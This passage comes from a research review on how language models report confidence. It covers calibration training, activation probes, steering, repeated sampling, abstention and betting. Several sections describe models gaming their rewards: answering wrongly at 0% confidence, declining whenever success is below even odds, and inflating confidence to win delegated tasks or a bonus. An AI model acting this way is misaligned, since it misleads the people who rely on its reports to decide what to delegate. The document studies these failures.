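| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets | None | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On familiar questions, RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error with little loss of accuracy. On other questions, it halved the error that correctness-only training left, but the remaining error of 0.21 is still large. A model with that error might state 80% confidence in answers that are right 59% of the time. Its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones carried over better, and AUROC hardly fell.

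The improvement came mainly from the reward, not from having the model reflect on its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-only model to analyse its doubts, its calibration error on familiar questions fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 even without such an analysis.

The RLCR model's confidence reports still contradict each other in some cases. When a model answers the same question several times and gives different answers, only one of which can be right, its confidence in them should add up to at most 100%. The RLCR model's totals stayed close to 100% on familiar questions but often exceeded it on unfamiliar ones, where it might give one answer at 70% and an incompatible one at 60%. The correctness-only model's totals were further from 100%.

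### Rewards that teach a model to fail

A model can also improve its calibration by giving answers it knows are wrong. If the Brier score is the only reward, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small model with this reward, and its accuracy fell almost to zero on every set of questions.

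Rewarding correctness as well prevents this only if the penalty for miscalibration isn't too heavy. If the Brier score counts double, an honest model with probability *p* of being correct has an expected reward of *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), or *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below a half. Giving up with 0% confidence earns zero, so the model earns more by giving up on every question it has less than an even chance of answering correctly.

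Tan and colleagues found this pattern on a version of Damani's questions. Compared with training for correctness alone, double weight reduced accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions, 43% to 23% on medium ones and 21% to 10% on hard ones. In some of these cases, the model just answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. It stopped answering correctly on one set of mathematics problems, but its accuracy barely changed on another. With RLCR's single weight, accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training.

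Several rewards are safe in this sense, but some penalise an overestimate less than an equally large underestimate. A perfect learner would report its true chance of being right under any of them, but real models learn imperfectly, and those trained on rewards that were more lenient on overestimates tended to be more overconfident. A developer can therefore use a proper scoring rule and still tilt its model towards confident reports.

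### Models that rarely try low numbers

Reinforcement learning can reward only the reports a model makes, so a model that almost never states 30% confidence gets almost no chance to learn when 30% would be right. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three open-weight models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their replies before training, and gave high numbers even when they were wrong.

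After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B still reported a few high confidence values most of the time. Its accuracy was 39% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on another, but its average confidence was only about 10% lower. The evidence on discrimination is mixed because the AUROC didn't rise during training, but on the final mathematics tests it was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the original model.

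Wang and colleagues' remedy is to teach the model to use a wider range of confidence figures before reinforcement learning begins. They show it its own answers with new confidence figures. Each figure is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the score for that answer, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a question 30% of the time, a right answer gets 65% and a wrong one 15%. They then balance the examples so that every figure appears equally often. With this preparation, RLCR's calibration error fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects.

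In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) fine-tuned the small model Gemma 3 4B to state how often it got a question right in ten attempts. To avoid teaching it errors, the pre-registered plan excluded questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong. Almost all the remaining examples stated 95% confidence, so the model had very few examples of low confidence to learn from. The AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell by nearly eight percentage points.

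When Cacioli put the excluded questions back, the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on randomly shuffled confidence figures stayed at chance, so the gain didn't come from learning the format. But the main model now stated almost no confidence levels except 5% and 95%, and its answers were right 22% of the time when it said 5% and 77% of the time when it said 95%. Its accuracy on these questions also fell by about as much as in the failed version. Cacioli put the excluded questions back after seeing the first result and describes the change as exploratory.

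### Retests and a threshold set by the user

RLCR's loss of accuracy wasn't small on every model. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, compared RLCR with correctness-only training on mathematics and found losses of 0.6, 2.0 and 7.4 percentage points on three models. On unfamiliar subjects, RLCR's calibration error was between 0.20 and 0.28, in line with Damani's result. Lee and Lee's own method has the model also state a confidence within its reasoning, and penalises it for confident reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. This reduced the calibration error on unfamiliar subjects to between 0.16 and 0.19 and the largest loss of accuracy to 2.8 points.

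A principal with a fixed threshold may not need the agent to report a number. The engineer, who should delegate only if the chance of success is above 80%, could state that figure and have the agent decline anything less likely to succeed. He, He and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. A right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the user's target. At a target of 80% a wrong answer scores −4, so answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right is above 80%.

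An earlier attempt with the same reward had failed because the model ignored the target. He and colleagues traced this partly to the training algorithm, which compares several replies to one question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. Suppose half of the replies are right, half are wrong and none decline to answer. After the division, the right ones count as +1 and the wrong ones as −1, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 4. The model therefore couldn't learn that a higher target means a larger penalty for mistakes. He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high targets, where the penalties would otherwise have dominated training.

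Their 4-billion-parameter model did respond to the accuracy target. When they raised the target from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% the user asked for.

### Calibration training where the report wins the work

In calibration training, a model's reward depends only on whether its answer is right and on the confidence it stated. Unlike the agent in the Confidence Game, it gains nothing from being trusted with a task, so it loses no reward by stating its confidence honestly. A coding agent may have had this training and still work in a setting where reporting high confidence gets it the task.

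No published study seems to have put a calibration-trained model in that position. Arghal and colleagues used an off-the-shelf model, and the calibration studies above tested their models on questions where nobody was deciding whether to delegate. A direct test would train one copy of a model with RLCR and another for correctness only, then ask both the mathematics questions plainly and inside the game. The RLCR model might keep reporting its confidence accurately even when the prompt mentions fees. But if it followed the prompt instead, it would also know better which tasks it needs to bluff on.

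A stronger test would include the fee in the training reward. Suppose a developer added a bonus of 0.04 to RLCR's reward for every report of at least 80%. Like the weather forecaster with a stake in the hall rental, a model would then gain by exaggerating: if its confidence were between 60% and 80%, it would get a higher reward by reporting 80%. It would probably learn this easily, because models already favour high numbers before training and so would make reports that get the bonus from the start.

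## Measurements of confidence inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can record the numbers it computes while it works and check whether these contain a better estimate of success than the one it states. If so, the model's overconfidence is at least partly a fault in its reporting.

### Token probabilities

Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens, or pieces of text, in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. Suppose the engineer asks which file contains a bug, and the model would write "parser.py" with probability 50%, "It's in parser.py" with 30% and "The bug is in parser.py" with 15%. No wording has a probability above 50%, but the model has a 95% chance of naming parser.py. That 95% can differ from the chance that the bug is in that file.

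Long answers also have lower probabilities than short ones. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 20-token answer has a total probability of 12%. Researchers therefore often average the logarithms of the token probabilities. This makes answers of different lengths comparable, but the resulting score isn't the probability that the answer is correct. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) had to choose a cutoff for this score using similar questions with known answers, and the best cutoff varied widely between sets of questions. With a suitable cutoff, the token probabilities of the older model GPT-3.5 correctly indicated whether its answer was right on 67% of factual questions. The model's statement that it was "certain" or "uncertain" did so on only 53%, which is worse than the 58% from assuming that every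 answer was wrong.

High token probabilities can also mislead. If a reasoning model has just worked out that the answer is 12, it will write "12" with near certainty whether or not the working was right. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) describes a method called P(True) that at least avoids the problem of wording. The researcher asks the model to judge whether its answer is correct and records the probability of a positive judgement.

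The leading developers withhold token probabilities for their current models, so these methods are mainly useful to those developers and to people who run open-weight models.

### How a probe works

Before a model produces token probabilities, the text passes through dozens of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) studied small models with 2,048 to 4,096 activations per token at each layer. Researchers use a linear probe to look for signs of confidence in these numbers.

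To train a probe, researchers collect many answers that they can mark as right or wrong and record the activations from one layer at a chosen point in each answer. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant to get a total *z*, and converts *z* to a probability, 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)). Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the probe's weights so that right answers get high probabilities and wrong answers get low ones.

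Probes are usually trained with the log score, a strictly proper scoring rule. A probe is not rewarded when the principal delegates, so its estimate is free of the conflict of interest that can distort an agent's report. The quality of the estimate depends on the answers in the probe's training set.

A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred answers perfectly by chance, so researchers test it on new questions. They put all attempts at the same question in either the training set or the test set, so that the probe isn't tested on near-copies of its training examples. They may also train a second probe on shuffled marks, which should make it do no better than chance on new questions.

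A probe that predicts success from the activations shows that they contain information about success, but the model may not use that information when it states its confidence. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the stated confidence changes.

### Where stated confidence comes from

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, made such changes in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The model answered trivia questions in a few words and then chose a label for its confidence. It might have computed its confidence only when prompted for it, or computed it while answering and stored the result.

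The experiment focused on the line break immediately after the answer. A language model processes text in order, so the activations there could not depend on the request for a confidence rating, which came later. Yet adding a pattern typical of high confidence to those activations made the model state higher confidence, and adding a low-confidence pattern made it state lower confidence. The same changes one token later had no effect.

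The researchers then copied the line-break activations from a question the model was unsure about into one it was confident about. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swapping activations between two questions it was equally confident about had no such effect, so the activations seem to encode confidence and not just the answer's content.

In another test, Kumaran and colleagues cut the links from the question and answer to the position where the model states its confidence. This changed the rating about 10% of the time, no more often than cutting irrelevant links did. With a short prompt, cutting the link from the line break to that position changed the rating up to 21% of the time. The model therefore seems to assess its answer while producing it, store the assessment just after the answer, and retrieve it when asked. If coding agents work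 the same way, an engineer who asks for a confidence figure gets an assessment the agent has already made, and has to ask separately for a fresh check.

This stored assessment contains information beyond token probabilities. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Despite the extra information, stated confidence was worse than the average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

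Kumaran and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller model and in the reasoning model Magistral Small. In Magistral Small, however, disrupting the line break alone had little effect, because the information was also spread across the written reasoning.

The stored state may partly be how ready the model is to commit to its answer, as Kumaran's behavioural experiments suggested. *Not One Belief* (2026) summarises further evidence from inside Gemma models. A state just after the answer encoded whether the model would later stand by that answer, and steering the activations along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the model abstained.

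### Accuracy and stated confidence as directions

A model that stores an assessment of its answer could be overconfident because the assessment is poor or because the model fails to use better information elsewhere in its activations. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They had three small open-weight models answer each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of right answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with the actual share, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence. Another probe predicted the confidence the model stated when the prompt asked for a rating without a solution.

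The activations for one question can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Each probe defines a direction in this space, and its reading depends on how far the point lies in that direction. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite. Miao and Ungar found a cosine below 0.04 between the accuracy and confidence directions. The two were almost perpendicular, like north and east, so changing the activations that control stated confidence needn't change those that indicate accuracy.

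This result is weaker evidence of a disconnect than it may seem. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions chosen at random are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the result shows only that the probes' directions have no special alignment. Readings along perpendicular directions can also be correlated. North and east are perpendicular, for example, but along a coast that runs north-east, towns further north are also further east.

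The angle also depends on the method and the prompt. When Miao and Ungar defined each direction as the difference between average activations in high and low cases, the cosine rose to 0.26 for prompts that asked the model only to rate its confidence. It fell as low as −0.63 for prompts that also asked it to solve the problem in the same reply. They attribute this reversal to the reasoning, but they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

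The steering test is more convincing because it shows that the confidence direction affects what the model writes. Miao and Ungar added or subtracted a multiple of this direction while the model rated its confidence on mathematics problems. They then combined it with the accuracy probe, steering the stated confidence on each question towards the probe's estimate.

| Model | Stated confidence, steered down | Unsteered | Steered up | Calibration error, unsteered | Calibration error, steered to the probe |
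|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18% | 45% | 86% | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 23% | 65% | 99% | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 66% | 93% | 0.360 | 0.107 |

A direction found on mathematics problems also worked on trivia and general knowledge, though more weakly in Qwen. Directions from the original models also shifted the confidence of versions trained to follow instructions. Token probabilities were very poorly calibrated here, with calibration errors between 0.68 and 0.75.

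Miao and Ungar conclude that these models contain the information needed to state their confidence accurately but don't use it when stating their confidence. The accuracy probe supports the claim that useful information is present. But the improvement in calibration exaggerates the benefit of looking inside the model, because the researchers rescaled the probe's output to fit known results and didn't rescale the stated numbers. The study also covered only three small models and questions with checkable answers.

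### A probe on a forecasting model

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast world events, such as where a court hearing would take place. Its prompt stated that the Brier score would determine its reward. Even so, forecasts it gave a 93% probability came true only 70% of the time, and those it gave 75% came true 44% of the time. The researchers trained a probe on the model's activations and compared its estimates with the model's stated probabilities on about 3,000 forecasts. They repeated the comparison with two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

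| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

On the specialised forecaster, the probe halved the calibration error but was no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones. A principal with a record of past forecasts could therefore gain about as much by correcting the stated numbers. She would read "93%" as 70% and "75%" as 44%, which keeps the forecasts in the same order. If her threshold for acting were 80%, this correction would stop her from acting on forecasts stated at 93%. It would also require far less data than the about 50,000 questions used to train the probe.

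Her correction might not work on other kinds of question. On news questions from a different source, the AUROC of the stated probabilities fell to 0.587, which rescaling cannot improve. The probe's calibration error also rose, to 0.140, but stayed below the stated probabilities' 0.178. The probe's figures may slightly overstate its performance, because the researchers seem to have chosen it after scoring hundreds of candidates on the main test questions.

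The GLM-4.5-Air results are better evidence for probes, because the higher AUROC means that the probe sorted forecasts in a way that rescaling couldn't match. Some of the model's reasoning contained a draft probability that the probe could have detected, but the advantage remained when the researchers removed those replies. When they removed GLM-4.7-Flash replies whose reasoning revealed the answer, the remaining advantage of 0.055 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

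Sarfati and colleagues compared a probe with rescaled confidence on competition mathematics, using a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. Rescaled confidence had a lower calibration error than the probe, at 0.125 against 0.143. But the probe had an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.865 for token probabilities, the best alternative. So even after calibration training, the activations contained information about success that was not in the best outside signal.

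The probe could also reveal influences missing from the written reasoning. When the researchers removed one news article from a prompt and the forecast changed noticeably, the reasoning showed no corresponding change in 23% of cases, so a principal who read only the reasoning would have no sign that the article mattered. In 79% of those cases, the probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the forecast.

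### Detecting an error without predicting failure

A probe can do one task almost perfectly and still fail at a closely related one. Goel and colleagues gave five small models arithmetic problems with several steps and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. A probe detected these planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98, and its AUROC was always above 0.91 on types of error missing from its training set. But the four models that answered without extended reasoning used no hedging words in any of the 258 replies that the researchers checked for each model.

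The same probe couldn't predict whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong. Its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is about chance. The models' stated confidence didn't predict this either, because they almost always gave the highest or lowest rating and were wrong about equally often with both. The engineer could use a probe like this to detect a mistake in the agent's earlier work, but not to predict whether the feature would fail.

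However, Goel and colleagues trained the probe to detect planted errors, not to predict failure, so a probe trained on final outcomes might have done better. Even without planted errors, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems, so there were few correct answers that an error could make wrong.

Acting on the probe's alarms was also difficult. Having the model redo each suspect step reduced the share of faulty problems that raised an alarm from nearly all to about a third, but it made almost as many right answers wrong as it corrected. Sampling several continuations and choosing the one with the lowest probe reading was safer. On Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected four answers and made none wrong, but each run took about ten times as much compute.

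### What a probe may be reading

A probe can predict success from the difficulty of the question, without detecting any self-assessment by the model. In the forecasting model, a probe at the end of the prompt, when the model had processed the question but not yet begun reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over prompt features such as the question's category. The paper argues that a model has to represent its own decision to refuse a question, but doesn't have to represent whether its answer is correct.

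Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether probes mainly detect how hard a question is. They predicted one model's success from another model's activations. If probes relied on a model's private assessment of its chances, another model's activations should have worked less well than its own. Across whole sets of questions, they mostly worked about as well. But the models succeeded or failed together on 75% to 80% of questions, so shared difficulty could have hidden any private information. On the questions where one model succeeded and the other failed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. Activations do seem to contain some private information about whether the model can recall a fact, but it accounts for only a small part of what probes detect.

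These probes read activations before the model answered, so they couldn't capture an assessment of the answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared different answers to the same question, which rules out question difficulty as an explanation. Early in the reasoning, activations predicted success across questions little better than question difficulty alone, but they could still help separate right from wrong answers to the same question. A good estimate of difficulty may be enough for an engineer deciding which requests to delegate, but she needs information about the attempts themselves to choose between two attempts at the same request.

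A probe may also track the model's own judgement of its answer, even when that judgement is wrong. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models answer questions about mathematics and films and then say whether each answer was correct. Probes trained to recognise right answers often gave higher scores to wrong answers that the models firmly endorsed than to right answers that they firmly rejected.

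This is a serious weakness for a principal, because such a probe could expose an agent that claims more confidence than its internal estimate supports, but not one whose estimate is wrong. If a coding agent misreads a request and its activations indicate that it succeeded, both its report and the probe may rate the feature highly. Lu selected cases of strong disagreement, though, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

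False answers may be especially hard to detect from a model's activations when they draw on real knowledge of the subject, for instance by naming the city where someone worked instead of the one where they were born. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. The activations for these false answers largely overlap with those for true ones, so standard detectors miss them. False answers that don't draw on such knowledge are easier to detect.

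Probes may also fail on new kinds of task. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for errors carried over only between tasks that required similar skills. Lu estimated separate directions for correctness and for the model's own judgement. The judgement direction carried over between mathematics and films in all four models, but the correctness direction, when transferred, did worse than chance on the disputed answers. Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting and mathematics probes held up better on new questions, but those questions involved the same general kind of task as in training. A firm that trains a probe on bug fixes should therefore test it again before using it on database migrations.

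### What access to activations adds

Anyone who can record a model's activations can also read its text, get its token probabilities and sample it repeatedly, so a probe is useful only if it adds information to these other signals. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the question, the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers into one predictor of errors. Adding activations raised its AUROC by about 0.004 when models had to recall cybersecurity identifiers and by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The identifier task left little room for improvement, since for one model the identifiers alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. Still, the small gains suggest that much of what a probe detects can also be found without activations, given enough other evidence.

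*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on a language model's activations and a few dozen known values often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did. This supports the view that a language model's text can omit information present in its activations, although the linear model estimated the statistics themselves, not confidence.

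Most principals can't use a probe because the developers of the strongest models don't share activations. A developer could run a probe and report the result, but customers would be relying on a figure from a firm that may profit when they delegate. Probe readings may also become uninformative if developers train models against them.

The finding of Ashuach and colleagues suggests a partial way around the engineer's lack of access to her closed coding agent's activations. If one model's activations can predict another's success, she could run her requests through an open-weight model and train a probe on its activations to predict when the agent will succeed. She would need a record of the agent's results but not its weights. Ashuach and colleagues tested this mainly on open-weight models of similar size answering short questions. The approach may work less well for a much stronger agent,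 which could succeed at requests that the smaller model represents as too hard.

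## Confidence inferred from repeated answers, abstentions and bets

A principal who sees only an agent's text, not the model's weights or activations, can still learn about the agent's confidence from how it behaves. She can ask the same question several times and compare the answers, let the agent decline to answer, or have it bet on being right.

### Asking the same question ten times

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same request can produce different answers in different runs. Most runs should give the same answer unless the model is guessing.

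Suppose the engineer starts an agent afresh ten times and asks each time which file contains a bug. The agent names parser.py six times, lexer.py three times and config.py once. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of answers that match the most common one, which is 60% here. But if the agent phrases all ten answers differently, a program that compares the exact text will find no agreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by grouping the answers by meaning before measuring their spread. Two answers belong in the same group if another language model judges that each implies the other, given the question.

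Semantic entropy is −Σ *s* ln *s*, where *s* is the share of answers in each group. For the ten answers it is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90.

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers named the same file and about 2.30 if each named a different one. Without the grouping, ten different phrasings would give an entropy of 2.30 even if they all named parser.py. The entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread. If the four dissenting answers had named four different files, agreement would still be 60%, but the entropy would be 1.23.

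This version only counts answers, so it works on closed models. Another version weights each answer by its token probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found the two perform about equally well. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping. The models were from the Llama 2 generation, so the exact figures are dated. Unlike a probe, the method needs no examples marked as right or wrong.

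The method can group answers incorrectly. A model asked when a television service was launched sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The method treated these as different meanings and classed the model as uncertain. Code is probably harder to group, since two patches can differ in every line and still do the same thing. The engineer could run the patches on the same inputs and group those that give the same results.

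### Errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch arbitrary errors, which change from run to run. It doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because its training data contained a common misconception. If a coding agent misreads an ambiguous request the same way every time, ten attempts will produce the same wrong feature.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 more answers to each question that a model got wrong, and classed an error as consistent if the meaning never changed. Semantic entropy detected the inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROC for the consistent ones was only 0.36 to 0.54, which is about chance or worse. This drop follows almost by definition, because the researchers selected errors on which the answers didn't vary. The comparison of model sizes is more worrying,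 because larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones but about as many consistent ones. If this continues, resampling will miss a growing share of the errors that remain.

On hard questions, a model can give the same answer consistently and still often be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 graduate students drew 50 answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, for 265,000 answers in total. On graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed 77% of the time, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement 62% of the time, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those cases.

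GPT-4.1 is an old model that doesn't reason at length before answering, so 48% is not a reliable estimate of current error rates. But Ding found a similar pattern in a small check of newer Claude models, which do reason. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 questions, and 36% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 20% of high-agreement answers were wrong.

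Part of the agreement came from the question format. When Ding shuffled the four options, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content on only 56% of questions. A model can therefore give the same answer repeatedly partly because it favours a position in the list. Changing irrelevant details between runs exposes this, so the engineer might reword her request each time instead of repeating it.

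She could also ask a different model, but the evidence on how much this helps is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. In Ding's study, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong, compared with a match rate of about 38% expected from their general preferences among the options. These figures aren't directly comparable, since Ding left out the questions that one of the models got right, and multiple choice allows only three wrong answers. Some of the official answers may also be mistaken. A second model seems worth asking, but its agreement is far from independent confirmation.

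Resampling is also less sensitive to some errors in long answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first false claim in a run of false claims with those that followed it, using small Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, although there were nearly four times as many of them. Once a model has written something false, the text that follows builds on it and the model's uncertainty quickly falls. An engineer who sampled several endings to a half-finished job might have the same problem, because every ending would build on the same early mistake.

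### Combining agreement with stated confidence

Agreement among repeated answers often separates right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does, even when it is less well calibrated. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found this in small Qwen2.5 models in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. The models' stated confidence looked well calibrated because it stayed close to their overall success rate, much as if an agent that is right 70% of the time said 70% for every answer. Agreement had a larger calibration error but about twice the resolution, meaning that success rates differed more between high and low agreement than between high and low stated confidence.

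Reasoning models may need less resampling, since a single run can consider and reject several solutions. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open-weight reasoning models on 17 sets of questions. They compared agreement among answers, the average confidence stated alongside the most common answer, and the simple average of the two. The table gives the AUROC for each measure.

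| Signal | Runs | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

With two runs, agreement can only be 50% or 100%, so it sorts answers very coarsely. Yet combining it with stated confidence after two runs worked better than either signal alone after eight. With just one extra run, an engineer can therefore improve the confidence estimate by asking the agent for its confidence each time and averaging that with the agreement.

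*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that aggregating several runs usually improved on a single stated confidence, but sometimes worsened calibration for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini on one set of questions. The paper suggests that this happened because the models were already right most of the time, so a few stray answers lowered their confidence too far.

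The number of runs can also depend on the question. In a simulation using the answers the students had collected, Ding stopped sampling once a consensus formed. This took about 20 answers per question instead of 50 and left the error rate unchanged.

### Declining to answer

If an agent is free to decline a question and uses its confidence to decide whether to answer, each answer reveals something about that confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models decide this way. Their four-phase experiment used 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

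In the first phase, the models had to answer every question. The researchers measured their confidence from token probabilities and from a label on a ten-step verbal scale. In the second phase, they let the models decline and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first phase predicted which ones, with an effect about ten times that of the question's difficulty or subject matter. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or decline.

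To test whether confidence causes the decision or only correlates with it, the researchers changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B in the third phase. They compared 25 questions on which the model was much more likely to answer than to decline with 25 on which it was only slightly more likely to answer, and calculated the average difference in activations. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. Without any change, Gemma declined 28.2% of them. At the strongest settings, it declined 7.0% when they added the difference and 66.5% when they subtracted it.

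Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift of confidence from declining towards the answers, and 26.2% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. This breakdown is less convincing than the intervention. Their measure of the shift includes the probability of declining, so it comes close to measuring the decision it is supposed to explain. The pattern may also encode willingness to answer, since they built it by contrasting answering with declining.

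In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. The models declined more often at higher thresholds, but GPT-4o declined far too often. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, yet it was already as likely to decline as to answer at a threshold of 46%. By the same fitted formula, at a threshold of 80%, it would need to be almost 99% confident to have an even chance of answering.

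In the second phase, the four models in the main analysis declined between 27% and 82% of questions. The researchers left out a fifth model because it declined only 4%. Gemma hardly responded to the threshold instruction until they reworded it. The engineer therefore can't interpret an agent's decision to answer without knowing how readily that agent declines.

Declining was also a weak sign of error. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them, and 69.1% of those it chose to answer. Assuming its other answers were the same in both cases, it declined about 340 questions that it would have got right and about 230 that it would have got wrong. A principal who has to do the declined work herself would do a lot of extra work for that small gain in accuracy.

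The verbal confidence label helped predict whether a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities, but it was worse at predicting whether the answer was right. This agrees with Kumaran's finding that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit to an answer, so a model that is confident but wrong will answer rather than decline.

### Betting on answers

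Bets could show a model's confidence more clearly than a plain yes or no. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three models predicted whether six other models would correctly answer each of 100 mathematics and logic questions. They only made predictions in one condition, while in the other they also received a million fictional coins and bet between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds.

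| Stake in coins | Bets | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Only two of the 170 largest bets lost, but those bets made up just 3% of the total, and the models were betting on other models' answers rather than their own. Much of the task was to recognise which models were strong. Four of the six answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, and the other two got only 22% and 38% right. Someone who knew this and always predicted success for the four and failure for the two would have been right 86% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the betting models.

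Timing may also explain part of the link between stakes and accuracy. The models learned the results after each of four rounds, and their accuracy rose from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last. By the start of the last round, their average balance had also grown from 1 million coins to 4.3 million, so they could bet much more when their predictions were better. The pilot also can't show that a stake reveals more than a stated percentage would, because the models weren't asked for a probability in either condition.

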